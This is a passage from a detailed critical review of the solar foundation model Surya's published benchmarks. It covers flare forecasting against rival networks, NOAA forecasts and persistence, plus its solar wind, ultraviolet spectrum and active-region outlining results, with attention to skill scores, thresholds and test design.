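| AlexNet | 430 | 640 | 395 | 8,535 |
| ResNet50 | 34 | 1,036 | 127 | 8,803 |

Surya's forecasts were cautious. They caught 46% of flaring periods but wrongly flagged only 2% of quiet ones, and almost three-quarters of the alarms were right. Surya outperformed AlexNet mainly by raising less than half as many false alarms, as it caught only 13% more flaring periods. The difference in false alarms is also why Surya's lead is largest in HSS, which Roy and colleagues attribute to robustness when flares are rare.

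Surya caught 46% of flaring windows, but its share of flares caught could be different because each flare appears in up to 24 windows. Surya might warn of nearly every flare, but only in the last 11 hours or so, or it might warn of half the flares a full day ahead and miss the others. These would be very different warning services with the same score. The paper doesn't report how many flares Surya caught or when it first warned of each, which would distinguish the two cases.

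The alarm threshold, which the paper doesn't give, also affects the result. With about eight quiet periods for every flaring one, an extra hit raises TSS as much as eight extra false alarms lower it. Surya produced well under one false alarm per hit, so a lower threshold would probably have raised its TSS above 0.436 but also caused more false alarms. Comparing that score with the TSS of a model whose makers tuned the threshold to maximize TSS would therefore put Surya at an unfair disadvantage.

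### How good the competition was

AlexNet is a 2012 model that was an early success in recognising objects in photographs. Roy and colleagues chose AlexNet and ResNet50 because earlier flare studies had used them, including work by Surya team members Chetraj Pandey and Berkay Aydin. AlexNet is therefore a reasonable reference point, but beating it doesn't show that Surya is among the best flare forecasters.

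ResNet50 scored near zero even though it is a newer and much deeper network. It raised an alarm in fewer than 2% of cases. Networks often default to one answer when that answer is far more common in the training data. ResNet50 may still have produced higher outputs for dangerous days than for quiet ones, but without crossing the threshold for an alarm. Either way, the low score seems to reflect a problem with the training or the threshold more than a limit of the design.

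The team's own earlier results support this. In the SuryaBench paper, Roy and colleagues tested five standard networks on the flare task:

| Model | TSS | HSS |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.359 | 0.354 |
| MobileNet | 0.326 | 0.312 |
| ResNet18 | 0.320 | 0.317 |
| ResNet34 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
| ResNet50 | 0.261 | 0.281 |

ResNet50's TSS is 0.261 in the SuryaBench paper and 0.018 in the Surya paper. AlexNet's TSS is almost the same in both, but its HSS differs (0.354 and 0.398), so the two papers don't report the same test run. They may have used different days, thresholds or training settings. The SuryaBench paper's F1 of 0.679 for AlexNet isn't directly comparable with Surya's 0.561, because it averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", and the F1 for "no" is always high when flares are rare. Surya's F1 would be about 0.76 if calculated the same way from the counts above.

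In the SuryaBench results, ResNets did worse the deeper they were. The team suspects overfitting, which also affected the larger pooling methods. Surya with LoRA has few adjustable parameters, which is an advantage when strong flares are scarce.

Three comparisons that would show more are missing:

- Surya's own network trained on flares from random starting values would show how much the pretraining helped.
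- A persistence forecast, which says "yes" whenever a strong flare occurred in the past 24 hours, would show how much of the skill goes beyond expecting active regions to stay active.
- AlexNet with exactly the same images would separate the effect of the model from that of its data. The SuryaBench paper describes the inputs of its standard networks only as the magnetic field "or other physical parameters".

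The developers also report only one score per model, without a range of uncertainty. If the scores come from the January validation days, the test covers 153 days, about 16 of them flaring. Surya caught 46% of the flaring days, and sampling error alone would make that figure uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points either way, while Surya and AlexNet differ by only about five points. The difference is somewhat more certain than this suggests, because both networks were tested on the same days, but different Januarys could have changed it considerably. A test on several full years would be much more reliable.

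Roy and colleagues call the fine-tuned models "proof-of-concept studies" that are "not optimized for end-to-end or operational forecasting use". In his slides, project scientist Muñoz-Jaramillo describes Surya as "competitive when finetuned", which fits the evidence better than most of the publicity does.

Others can, in principle, check the scores. Georgia State University's flare team has released *Surya Flare Forecasting Models*, which contains its fine-tuned networks for C-, M- and X-class flares and the standard networks it compared them with. The release page lists no scores. Repeating the full experiment requires about 70 terabytes of hourly images from 2010 to 2024.

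### Where the 16% comes from

The best-known figure for Surya, a 16% improvement in flare forecasting, doesn't match the published scores. Surya's TSS is 22% higher than AlexNet's, its HSS is 31% higher and its F1 is 24% higher. Its TSS is about 24 times that of ResNet50.

When NASA announced the model on 20 August 2025, it first gave the improvement as 15%. An editor's note changed this to 16% the same day but did not include a calculation. A later copy of *Surya 1.0*, the model's description on Hugging Face, still gave 15%. Other accounts used the number to describe different things. Live Science's *IBM and NASA create first-of-its-kind AI*, for example, applied it to forecasts one and two hours ahead.

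| Source | Improvement | Forecast | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, announcement as first published | 15% | unclear; follows a sentence on two-hour images | "existing benchmarks" |
| NASA, announcement as corrected | 16% | unclear, as above | "existing benchmarks" |
| *Surya 1.0* | 15% | next 24 hours | "existing benchmarks" |
| NASA, longer account | up to 16% | next 24 hours | "state-of-the-art models" |
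| IBM Research | 16% in "accuracy" | flare classification | "existing methods" |
| Engadget, from IBM's Bernabe-Moreno | 16% more accurate | next 24 hours | past systems |
| Leese | 16% in accuracy | two hours ahead | "the benchmark" |
| Live Science | 16% | one and two hours ahead | existing methods |

The most detailed accounts of the task link the number to the 24-hour forecast. This is almost certainly correct, because the developers published no flare score for the two-hour images.

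IBM Research probably used "accuracy" loosely to mean one of the skill scores, because a 16% improvement in accuracy in the strict sense isn't possible here. Flares occurred in 11% of periods, so always answering "no" is right 89% of the time, and a 16% improvement on that would be more than 100%. By the counts above, Surya was right in 92% of cases and AlexNet in just under 90%.

The 16% figure does not appear in the Surya paper, the SuryaBench paper or the code repository, and it can't be calculated from the scores in either paper. An adapted copy of the repository, terrastackai's *terratorch-surya*, lists the TSS scores of 0.436 and 0.358 and gives the improvement as 22%. The 16% and 15% figures could both have come from an earlier training run with a lower score. A TSS of about 0.415 would have been 16% better than AlexNet's, and one of about 0.412 would have been 15% better. Neither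 paper reports such a run, and the origin of the 16% figure remains unknown.

The 22% figure is at least traceable, though what it shows has also been overstated. SpaceML's *Getting Started*, a guide for researchers learning to fine-tune Surya, calls it an improvement over the "prior state-of-the-art", but the comparison was with AlexNet.

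## Independent tests and rival flare forecasts

In October 2026 Bauer and colleagues published what appears to be the only flare test of Surya by researchers outside the project. They work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, the Instituto de Astrofísica de Canarias and other institutions. They fine-tuned Surya to compare it with ARENA, their own flare forecaster. On dates not used to train Surya, it reached a True Skill Statistic (TSS) of 0.48, close to the 0.436 its developers reported. It raised far fewer false alarms than three much smaller or simpler rivals, but it also missed more flares. Much of that difference may come from the alarm threshold rather than from skill.

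### How the retest worked

Bauer and colleagues used the same task as the developers' test, a yes-or-no flare forecast for the next 24 hours. They tested Surya only on dates after 2019 because its pretraining had already included images of most flares from 2011 to 2019.

To train for flares, they used images taken every two hours from 2010 to 2016 and discarded quiet examples until flaring and quiet ones were about equally common. When they trained ARENA without this step, it predicted no flare almost every time. They left the test data in its natural proportions, except that they dropped all times with no active region on the disk. Those times are easy to predict correctly, and there were many of them around the solar minimum in 2020, so dropping them made the test somewhat harder than one covering every hour of the period.

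They compared Surya with three other forecasters:

- **A small full-disk network.** This is a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters, a thirtieth of Surya's number. It receives seven of the 13 channels, with the whole Sun reduced from 4,096 to 224 pixels across, so each image has about 334 times fewer pixels.
- **ARENA.** The same small network examines an enlarged or reduced cutout of each active region. An attention layer then decides how much each region should count and combines them into one answer. An observation has seven regions on average and up to 24.
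- **P-CNN.** Francisco and colleagues published this network in 2025. It divides the disk into fixed rectangular tiles, calculates a flare probability for each and uses the highest as the forecast for the whole Sun.

Francisco and colleagues trained separate versions of P-CNN on ultraviolet images and on magnetic maps, and the best ultraviolet version did better. They had not released their code, so Bauer and colleagues used the published P-CNN scores and tested the other models on data from the same period, January 2020 to April 2023.

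| Model | TSS | HSS | F1 | Alarms that were right | Flaring times caught | Quiet times wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surya | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 54% | 57% | 10% |
| P-CNN | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 39% | 82% | 24% |
| Full-disk network | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 34% | 81% | 29% |
| ARENA | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 31% | 87% | 36% |

Surya has the best Heidke Skill Score (HSS), the best F1 and the most reliable alarms, but the lowest TSS.

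### The scores as alarms

The scores imply that strong flares followed about 16% or 17% of the test times. The table below uses 17% to show what 1,000 forecasts from each model would look like.

| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surya | 97 | 73 | 83 | 747 |
| P-CNN | 139 | 31 | 199 | 631 |
| Full-disk network | 138 | 32 | 241 | 589 |
| ARENA | 148 | 22 | 299 | 531 |

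The full-disk network had 41 more hits than Surya but also 158 more false alarms, almost four for every extra hit. Its TSS is still higher, because with 170 flaring times and 830 quiet ones, one extra hit raises TSS as much as 4.9 extra false alarms lower it. False alarms count more heavily in HSS and F1, and the network scores lower than Surya on both.

Which view is right depends on the user. An astronaut who can easily delay a spacewalk might accept four false alarms for one more correct warning, but a satellite operator who has to shut down instruments might not.

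Some false alarms are also less wrong than the table suggests. Bauer and colleagues found that many of ARENA's errors from 2017 fell just before or after a run of correct alarms. That July, ARENA's flare probability stayed high while one dangerous region was in view and fell when the region disappeared on 18 July. The region produced two strong flares, but alarms more than 24 hours before a flare counted as false. Bauer and colleagues don't report whether Surya's false alarms follow the same pattern.

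### Threshold or skill?

Bauer and colleagues counted an output of 0.5 or above, on a scale from 0 to 1, as an alarm for the models they ran. Some networks tend to produce higher outputs than others, so the same threshold can result in more alarms from one network than from another.

It helps to know which threshold gives the highest TSS. Let B be the share of times that are followed by a flare, and consider adding an alarm at a time when the real chance of a flare is p. On average, the extra alarm raises the share of flares caught in proportion to p / B, and the share of quiet times flagged in proportion to (1 − p) / (1 − B). TSS goes up if:

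p / B > (1 − p) / (1 − B), which is the same as p > B

So a forecaster gets the best TSS by raising an alarm whenever the chance of a flare is above average, which in this test is about 17%.

Training on balanced data has nearly the same effect. A network that has seen equal numbers of flaring and quiet examples overestimates the chance of a flare when flares are rarer. To correct its output q, one multiplies the odds by the odds of a flare in the test data:

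p / (1 − p) = q / (1 − q) × B / (1 − B)

When B is 17%, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real chance of 17%, and an output of 0.83 corresponds to a real chance of 50%. A network that fitted its balanced training data well would therefore be close to its best TSS at a threshold of 0.5, but with many false alarms. The full-disk network and ARENA behaved roughly like this. Surya flagged only 10% of quiet times, as it might with a higher threshold. Bauer and colleagues used balanced training for Surya too, and they don't explain why it predicted flares less readily.

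A rough calculation shows how much the threshold could matter. Suppose a model's outputs for flaring times and for quiet times form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves then measures how well the model separates the two, wherever the threshold lies. In standard deviations, it is:

d = z(share of flaring times caught) + z(share of quiet times left unflagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. For Surya, d is 0.18 + 1.28 = 1.46. For the full-disk network, it is almost the same, at 0.88 + 0.55 = 1.43. We can use d to estimate how many flaring times each model would catch if they all flagged 10% of quiet times, as Surya did.

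| Model | d | Estimated share caught with 10% of quiet times flagged |
|---|---|---|
| P-CNN | 1.62 | 63% |
| ARENA | 1.48 | 58% |
| Surya | 1.46 | 57% |
| Full-disk network | 1.43 | 56% |

On this assumption, Surya, ARENA and the full-disk network are about equally skilled, and P-CNN is slightly ahead. Surya's advantage in HSS and its disadvantage in TSS would both disappear if the thresholds were matched. Real outputs may not follow bell curves of equal width, so the estimate shows only that the threshold could account for the differences.

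Researchers could settle the question using the models' stored outputs, without new training. They could move the threshold from 0 to 1 and plot the share of flares caught against the share of quiet times flagged, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If Surya's curve were above another model's everywhere, Surya would be better at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen flaring time gets a higher output than a randomly chosen quiet one. They could also set each model's threshold on separate validation data so that all the models flag the same share of quiet times, then compare how many flares each catches in the test. Bauer and colleagues report neither comparison for Surya.

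### How far to trust the comparison

Bauer and colleagues warn that their table is not "a fully controlled benchmark", because the models differ in training data and in how the images were prepared. P-CNN's training data ran to the end of 2019, about three years longer than the data used to train the others on flares. The scores for P-CNN, ARENA and the full-disk network are also based on the averaged outputs of five separately trained copies of each model, and averaging usually improves a forecast a little. Surya's score comes from a single copy, partly because five would have needed too much computing.

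Bauer and colleagues may not have fine-tuned Surya as well as possible. Their paper doesn't state how they combined Surya's 65,536 tokens into one answer or how many parameters they adjusted, and Surya's developers had found that both choices matter. A team that knows the model well might therefore get better results than this retest did.

The test period covers 1,216 days, so a flare rate of 17% amounts to at most about 200 days of flaring times, many of them from the same active regions. Sampling error makes the 57% uncertain by at least 3 or 4 percentage points either way. The gaps in TSS between Surya, ARENA and the full-disk network are no larger than that. P-CNN's lead of 0.10 is harder to attribute to chance. The period also ends before the solar maximum of 2024, so it excludes the May 2024 eruptions.

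Even with these reservations, the full-disk network's result suggests that full resolution and pretraining on nine years of data don't give Surya a large advantage in 24-hour flare forecasts. The full-disk network had no pretraining, far fewer parameters and images in which a typical active region covers only a few pixels, yet it performed about as well as Surya. Differences in method could still hide a small advantage. Bauer and colleagues didn't train Surya's network from random starting values either, so the effect of pretraining remains unmeasured.

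The retest confirms that Surya has skill on years it was not trained on. The retest's TSS is slightly higher than the developers', but its HSS is lower (0.46 against 0.522), even though flares were more common in the retest. The developers' version wrongly predicted flares for only about 2% of quiet times and caught 46% of flaring ones. The bell-curve calculation gives a d of about 1.9 for those rates, a clearly better separation of flaring from quiet times than in the retest. The developers may have fine-tuned the model more successfully, or their test days may have been easier.

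Other adaptations of Surya add little information about flares, because *Surya Flare Forecasting Models* includes no scores and *Cross-Modal Solar Image Synthesis* doesn't cover flare forecasting.

### NOAA's forecasts and persistence

NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center publishes official daily probabilities of M- and X-class flares. Human forecasters produce them by starting with historical flare rates and adjusting them. Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, checked these probabilities against the flares that occurred on 9,828 days. An M-class flare occurred on 20.6% of those days.

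They also tested several simple forecasts that need almost no computation. Persistence predicts a flare for tomorrow if there was one today. A statistical method called naive Bayes uses only the sunspot number and the number of days since the last flare. The table shows the results for forecasting M-class flares one day ahead.

| Forecast | Flaring days caught | Alarms that were right | TSS | HSS | F1 |
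|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA, alarm at 50% or above | 53% | 62% | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| NOAA, alarm at 20% or above | 86% | 44% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Persistence | 57% | 57% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Naive Bayes, alarm at 50% or above | 93% | 35% | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The first two rows contain the same forecasts, so only the threshold can explain the difference in their scores. Lowering it from 50% to 20% raised the share of quiet days wrongly flagged from about 8% to 28%, increased TSS by 0.14 and reduced HSS by 0.04. The difference between Surya and P-CNN in the retest is very similar.

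Camporeale and Berger conclude that NOAA's forecasts don't outperform the free ones. With alarms at 50%, that is correct for M-class flares, and the result for X-class flares is worse: NOAA caught 8% of X-class days, and persistence caught 21%. At the 20% threshold, however, NOAA's TSS for M-class flares is 0.58, compared with 0.46 for persistence and 0.54 for a logistic regression with its own best threshold. The verdict therefore depends on the threshold and the score. (The thresholds seem to have been chosen on the same days that supplied the scores, which flatters all the forecasts that have one.)

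For TSS, the best threshold of a well-calibrated forecast is the average flare rate, as derived above. That rate was 20.6% for M-class flares, almost exactly the best threshold Camporeale and Berger found for NOAA's forecasts. They also treat this low threshold as a sign that NOAA's probabilities are badly calibrated, because they expect a well-calibrated forecast to do best near 50%. But their comparison of forecast probabilities with outcomes shows that the one-day M-class probabilities were generally accurate. The X-class probabilities were too high, especially above 20%.

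Persistence works because active regions keep flaring. After a day with an M-class flare, the chance of another the next day was above 50%, more than twice the average. An earlier check of Japan's official forecasts, *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (2017), also found little difference between them and persistence, except a slight one for flares of class M or above.

Surya's results in the retest are close to those of persistence over 26 years. Both caught 57% of flaring periods and had an HSS of 0.46, while TSS was 0.48 for Surya and 0.46 for persistence. But the periods and tasks differ. Camporeale and Berger counted calendar days with an M-class flare, while Bauer and colleagues counted rolling 24-hour windows with a flare of class M or X and left out times without active regions. Persistence may have been better or worse than usual from 2020 to 2023.

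Neither Bauer and colleagues nor Surya's developers report comparing the model with persistence, a rule that forecasts a repeat of the last 24 hours, so it isn't known whether Surya forecasts strong flares better than that rule does. Testing persistence on the retest's dates would need only the public list of flares and a few lines of code.

A harder test would include only the first strong flare after a long quiet spell. Persistence always misses these flares, so any skill would have to come from signs in the images. They also matter most for planning a spacewalk, because a mission controller would be inclined to go ahead when the Sun is quiet. According to Camporeale and Berger, NOAA's forecasts do especially badly in this situation. Surya's score on such a test is unknown.

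### Forecasts for single active regions

Several recent models report much higher TSS values than Surya, but most of them forecast flares from one active region at a time. *JW-Flare* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Qwen2-VL, an open language model with 7 billion parameters that also accepts images. The model receives a series of 15 magnetic maps covering three hours, along with text giving the region's total magnetic flux and the length of the line between opposite polarities. It then predicts whether the region will flare in the next 24 hours.

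| Flares forecast by JW-Flare | Share caught | Alarms that were right | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 and above | 84% | 55% | 0.61 |
| M5 and above | 97% | 9% | 0.88 |
| X1 and above | 100% | 8% | 0.95 |

JW-Flare has no version for flares of M1 and above, so none of these rows matches Surya's task. The X-class result has the highest TSS, with 79 hits, no misses and 937 false alarms among 18,949 samples. About 12 in every 13 alarms were false, but TSS stays high because the false alarms are only 5% of the samples without an X-class flare. Camporeale and Berger criticise the habit in flare research of reporting a TSS above 0.8 without mentioning a false alarm rate that would make the model unusable in practice.

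Most of JW-Flare's false alarms for X-class flares came before a weaker flare. An M-class flare followed 290 of them, a C-class flare followed 553, and no flare of class C or above followed the other 94.

The 79 hits are also samples rather than separate flares, as the abstract describes them, and one flare can produce several samples. Before Shao and colleagues grouped the images into series, the corresponding test set had 351 images from the 24 hours before an X-class flare. At one image every 12 minutes, 351 images cover about 70 hours, or roughly three full 24-hour windows, so the perfect record probably depends on only a few flares.

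JW-Flare also did worse on newer data. Its training data ended in 2018. On magnetic maps from January to June 2024, it detected 71% of flaring samples, 12% of its alarms were correct, and its TSS was 0.64. Shao and colleagues attribute the drop to the time gap and the different level of solar activity.

A later dataset from the same group, described in *JW-FD_V2* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), includes the M1 threshold. The group divided about two million magnetic images into training, validation and test sets, keeping all images of each active region in the same set. They trained four standard models on a sample of the 1.6 million training images. For flares of M1 and above, TSS ranged from 0.61 to 0.70, and 17% to 21% of alarms were correct. The model with the highest TSS caught 87% of flaring samples and wrongly flagged 17% of quiet ones.

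These figures can't simply be placed next to Surya's 0.48 because forecasting for a single region is a different problem. Most regions are small and never produce a strong flare, which supplies many easy correct negatives. A forecast for the whole Sun also has more chances to go wrong. Suppose there are seven regions on the disk, none of them about to flare, and a model wrongly flags each one 17% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it raises at least one false alarm is:

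1 − 0.83⁷ = 0.73

A model that is wrong about 17% of quiet regions would then be wrong about 73% of quiet days if its errors were independent. The true figure would be lower because models tend to flag the same complex regions repeatedly. But a whole-Sun forecast built from a region model would still have a lower TSS than the region model itself, unless its developers set a stricter threshold.

JW-Flare is built on Qwen2-VL, which was pretrained on general text and images. So was SigLIP2, the image network that *Solar flare forecasting with foundational transformer models* (2025) adapts to flares. Testing such a model on the same days as Surya would show whether pretraining on solar data is more useful for flare forecasts than pretraining on general data.

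### Why scores from different tests can't be ranked

The table below shows how much ARENA's scores change across test sets when the model stays the same. The fourth row gives the ensemble's score, and the other rows give median scores for five copies of the model. The flare rates are estimates based on the other scores, except for the 4%, which Bauer and colleagues report.

| Test set | Flaring times | Caught | Wrongly flagged | TSS | HSS |
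|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation months, 2010–2016 | about 22% | 70% | 23% | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 2017–2024 | about 24% | 94% | 33% | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 2017 | about 5% | 82% | 12% | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| January 2020 to April 2023 | about 16% | 87% | 36% | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 2017, flares from known regions only | 4% | 92% | 12% | 0.79 | 0.33 |

A change in the flare rate alone should affect HSS but not TSS, yet ARENA's TSS ranges from 0.48 to 0.79. TSS corrects for the number of quiet times, but not for how difficult they are to classify. In a year of low activity, most quiet times have only simple regions on the disk, which are easy to identify as harmless. In an active year, complex regions are in view almost every day, including many days without a strong flare. ARENA wrongly flagged 12% of quiet times in 2017, but 33% from 2017 to 2024.

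The choice of flares also affects the score. For the last row, Bauer and colleagues removed the 2017 flares for which a catalogue didn't identify the source region. This eliminated about 70% of ARENA's misses but only 20% of its hits, and raised TSS by 0.10 with no change to the model. A dataset that includes only flares with a known source may therefore leave out some of the flares that are hardest to forecast.

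On the same dates, ARENA's HSS was 0.30 and Surya's was 0.46. ARENA's abstract gives an HSS of 0.45, close to Surya's, and describes it as comparable to other approaches, but that score covers 2017–2024.

NOAA's change to its X-ray scaling also makes tests differ. A C8 flare in an old list becomes an M1.1 in a corrected one, so two tests of "M1 and above" can count different flares if they use different catalogues.

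Tests on past data may also be a poor guide to how a model will perform in daily use. Shao and colleagues cite FlareCast, a system that forecasts from series of magnetic maps and had a TSS of 0.79 for flares of class M and above on its test data. When it ran from August to November 2024, it correctly classified 81% of X-class cases and 63% of M-class cases, but only 58% of cases without a flare. Surya's published flare scores all come from tests on archived images.

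## Tests on solar wind, ultraviolet output and active regions

Pretraining a foundation model is worthwhile only if it helps with many tasks, so besides flare forecasting, Surya's developers fine-tuned it to forecast solar wind speed, estimate the Sun's ultraviolet spectrum and outline active regions. On all three tasks, Surya beat the networks they trained for comparison. The solar wind result is the most useful. The ultraviolet result is close to a tie with an existing model, and the outlining test mostly measures how well Surya can copy a simple rule. NASA also lists forecasting new active regions as a task, but the developers published no score for Surya on it.

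| Task | Measure | Surya | Best comparison network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar wind speed in four days | typical error (km/s) | 75.9 | 93.8 (ResNet50) | 19% lower |
| Ultraviolet spectrum | average percentage error | 1.48% | 1.68% (AlexNet) | 12% lower |
| Outlining active regions | overlap with the labels (0 to 1) | 0.768 | 0.688 (U-Net) | 12% higher |
| Emergence of new active regions | – | none published | – | – |

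The same pretrained network performed best in each test, which is some evidence that it can be reused across tasks. The comparison networks were less consistent. ResNet50 did better than AlexNet on the solar wind, but its percentage error on the ultraviolet spectrum was five times AlexNet's. This inconsistency also suggests that nobody tuned the comparison networks carefully for each task, which would make them easier to beat.

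As with flares, the developers didn't train Surya's network on these tasks from random starting values, so it is unknown how much pretraining helped. Roy and colleagues point out that Surya got the best wind forecast after 10,000 training steps, compared with 18,000 for AlexNet and 20,000 for ResNet50. The 10,000 figure excludes Surya's 160,000 pretraining steps, and each step takes far more computing in a network of Surya's size.

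### Solar wind speed

The wind forecast is a single number, the speed of the solar wind near Earth four days after the images were taken. The correct values come from the ACE satellite, which measures the wind about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun. In the SuryaBench paper, Roy and colleagues describe 120,748 hourly values from 2010 to 2023. The speeds range from 240 to 880 km/s and are most often around 400 km/s.

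Solar wind typically takes four days to cover the 150 million kilometres to Earth, at a speed of 434 km/s. A stream at 700 km/s takes about two and a half days, so to arrive four days after the images are taken, it must leave the Sun a day and a half after them, when the Sun has turned by another 20 degrees. To forecast such a stream, the network has to identify its source before the source faces Earth. This is possible because fast wind usually comes from coronal holes, large areas where the magnetic field opens into space. They look dark in ultraviolet images and often last for months. A CME that erupts after the images are taken and reaches Earth within the four days is much harder to forecast.

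Surya predicted the speed with a root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) of 75.9 km/s and an average absolute error of 58.1 km/s. Roy and colleagues also collected published results for other methods, including WindNet, an earlier neural network whose lead author, Vishal Upendran, also worked on Surya.

| Forecast | What it uses | RMSE (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | SDO images | 118.6 |
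| Empirical formula | coronal holes | 108.2 |
| WSA model | magnetic maps of the surface | 99.5 |
| ResNet50 | SDO images | 93.8 |
| 27-day repeat | wind speed 27 days earlier | 89 |
| WindNet | ultraviolet images at 211 or 193 Å | 85.9 or 84.3 |
| Surya | SDO images | 75.9 |
| Models that also use recent wind speeds | SDO images or coronal holes, and wind measurements | 61 to 71 |
| Physics simulations of selected solar rotations | settings adjusted to each rotation | 47 to 85 |

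The 27-day repeat is a persistence forecast for the solar wind. It works because a coronal hole that lasts for months sends its stream past Earth once per solar rotation. Surya's error is 15% lower than this forecast's and 10% lower than the better WindNet version's.

The table omits an even simpler forecast, which is to predict the average speed every time. Its RMSE would equal the standard deviation of the speeds, usually about 90 to 100 km/s for hourly solar wind data. If the test data were similar, ResNet50 did no better than this constant forecast, and AlexNet did worse. Surya would then account for roughly 30% to 40% of the variation in speed. That is real skill, but the 36% improvement over AlexNet is a poor measure of it.

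Most of the other results in the table come from different dates, because each team tested its model on the years it had set aside, so Roy and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison. Some of those years have mostly steady, recurring streams, and others have many CMEs. A model's error depends on how much the wind varied. For example, a model that always accounts for 36% of the variation has an RMSE of 64 km/s when the wind speed's standard deviation is 80 km/s, and 80 km/s when it is 100 km/s. That 16 km/s difference is larger than the gap between Surya and the 27-day repeat, so only a test on the same dates could show how far ahead Surya is.

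The Surya paper doesn't give the dates of its own solar wind test. Its table also lists the MSE on validation data, and the square root of Surya's value is 75.5 km/s, almost the same as the published RMSE. The same is true of both comparison networks. The published errors may therefore come from data that the developers also used to choose settings, which would make the errors slightly too low.

Recurring solar wind streams could also inflate test scores. If the training data include images from 27 days before or after a test day, they may show the same coronal hole in the same position, followed by nearly the same wind speed. A network could then do well by matching the hole to the speed in the training data. A two-week buffer between training and test periods is too short to prevent this. The problem matters more for wind than for flares, because wind speeds often repeat after one rotation,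 while a region rarely flares at the same hour one rotation later.

The models with errors of 61 to 71 km/s use information that Surya lacks, including past wind measurements, and Roy and colleagues call a comparison with them unfair. It is unfair as a test of what can be learned from images alone, but a forecaster also has the wind measurements and would use the more accurate model. The 27-day repeat also relies on past wind measurements, yet Roy and colleagues count it among the methods Surya beat. Adding recent wind speeds to Surya's input would be an obvious next experiment.

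The physics simulations are weaker competition for Surya than their lowest error of 47 km/s suggests, because researchers adjusted the settings separately for each solar rotation they simulated. A forecaster can't do that before the rotation is over.

### The ultraviolet spectrum

The ultraviolet task tests whether Surya can estimate present conditions rather than forecast them. Surya uses SDO's images to estimate how much extreme ultraviolet light the whole Sun is emitting at that moment in each of 1,343 narrow bands between 5 and 35 nanometres. These estimates are useful for calculating satellite drag and radio conditions.

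The correct answers come from MEGS-A, a now-defunct sensor in EVE, the third instrument on SDO. A model that reproduces the sensor's measurements from images could continue the record. One of the four tests of SDO-FM, the earlier foundation model, was similar.

| Model | Average percentage error | Average absolute error | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surya | 1.48% | 0.0045 | 0.000126 |
| AlexNet | 1.68% | 0.0062 | 0.000131 |
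| ResNet50 | 8.86% | 0.0530 | 0.003041 |
| FISM | 1.5% | not given | 0.00031 |

Roy and colleagues tested Surya on the same data as the Flare Irradiance Spectral Model (FISM), which they call the current operational model, so this comparison is cleaner than the one for the solar wind. The two models' percentage errors are practically equal. Surya's practical advantage is that it needs only AIA and HMI images, while FISM combines measurements from several instruments with three indirect measures of solar activity, including a ground-based radio measurement.

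Surya's MSE is less than half of FISM's. Because squaring gives large errors more weight, Roy and colleagues conclude that Surya is better at capturing extreme events such as large flares. The evidence for this is weak. AlexNet's MSE is also less than half of FISM's and only 4% above Surya's, so most of the advantage over FISM doesn't depend on Surya's design or pretraining. The SuryaBench team also removed moments when flares had overexposed AIA's images. Large flares often do this, so the test probably leaves out many of the events the claim is about.

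The paper's discussion gives absolute errors of 0.0043 for Surya, 0.0065 for AlexNet and 0.0256 for ResNet50, which differ from those in its table. The models rank in the same order, but ResNet50's error is half as large as in the table. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two sets of numbers probably come from different training runs.

The developers must have rescaled the light measurements before calculating the average error of 0.0045. Values in the SuryaBench dataset range from 0.000000001 to 0.011, so an error of that size would be enormous on the original scale. The percentages seem to refer to the rescaled values as well, because if an average error of 0.0045 amounts to 1.48%, a typical value must be about 0.3, far above any of the measurements.

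The meaning of Surya's 1.48% error depends on how the developers scaled the values. If they used a logarithmic scale on which the weakest measurement is 0 and the strongest is 1, an average error of 0.0045 on that scale would correspond to an error of 7% or 8% in the actual amount of light. The comparisons with AlexNet and ResNet50 would still hold, because all three networks presumably used the same scale. But Roy and colleagues also compare the 1.48% with the median error of 1.6% that a 2019 network achieved on individual spectral lines. (Surya's project scientist, Muñoz-Jaramillo, was one of that network's developers.) If the 1.6% refers to actual light and the 1.48% to a logarithmic scale, the two percentages aren't comparable.

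The Surya paper also reports no U-Net result for the ultraviolet spectrum. In the SuryaBench paper, Roy and colleagues found that U-Nets, which process an image at several levels of detail, did much better on this task than ResNets. The RMSE was 0.075 for a U-Net and 0.145 for ResNet50. These scores need checking, because the ResNet rows in the SuryaBench ultraviolet table repeat numbers from its solar wind table, probably by mistake, and ResNet18's average absolute error is larger than its RMSE, which is mathematically impossible. The published training curves still support ranking U-Nets above ResNets, because the U-Nets reached a lower final loss.

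### Outlining active regions

In the outlining task, the network marks every pixel that belongs to an active region with a polarity inversion line, a boundary between areas of opposite magnetic polarity. The SuryaBench team produced the correct outlines with a fixed procedure that it applied to HMI's line-of-sight magnetic map:

1. Mark all pixels with a field above +50 gauss on one map and all those below −50 gauss on another.
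2. Delete patches smaller than 100 pixels from both maps.
3. Enlarge the remaining patches with a filter 10 pixels wide.
4. Find the places where enlarged positive and negative patches overlap. These contain the inversion lines.
5. Keep only the active regions that include such a place.

Roy and colleagues describe 119,454 outlines made this way, at a rate of about one per hour from 2011 to 2024.

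They scored the results by intersection over union (IoU). With TP for the pixels that both the model and the label mark, FP for those that only the model marks and FN for those that only the label marks:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

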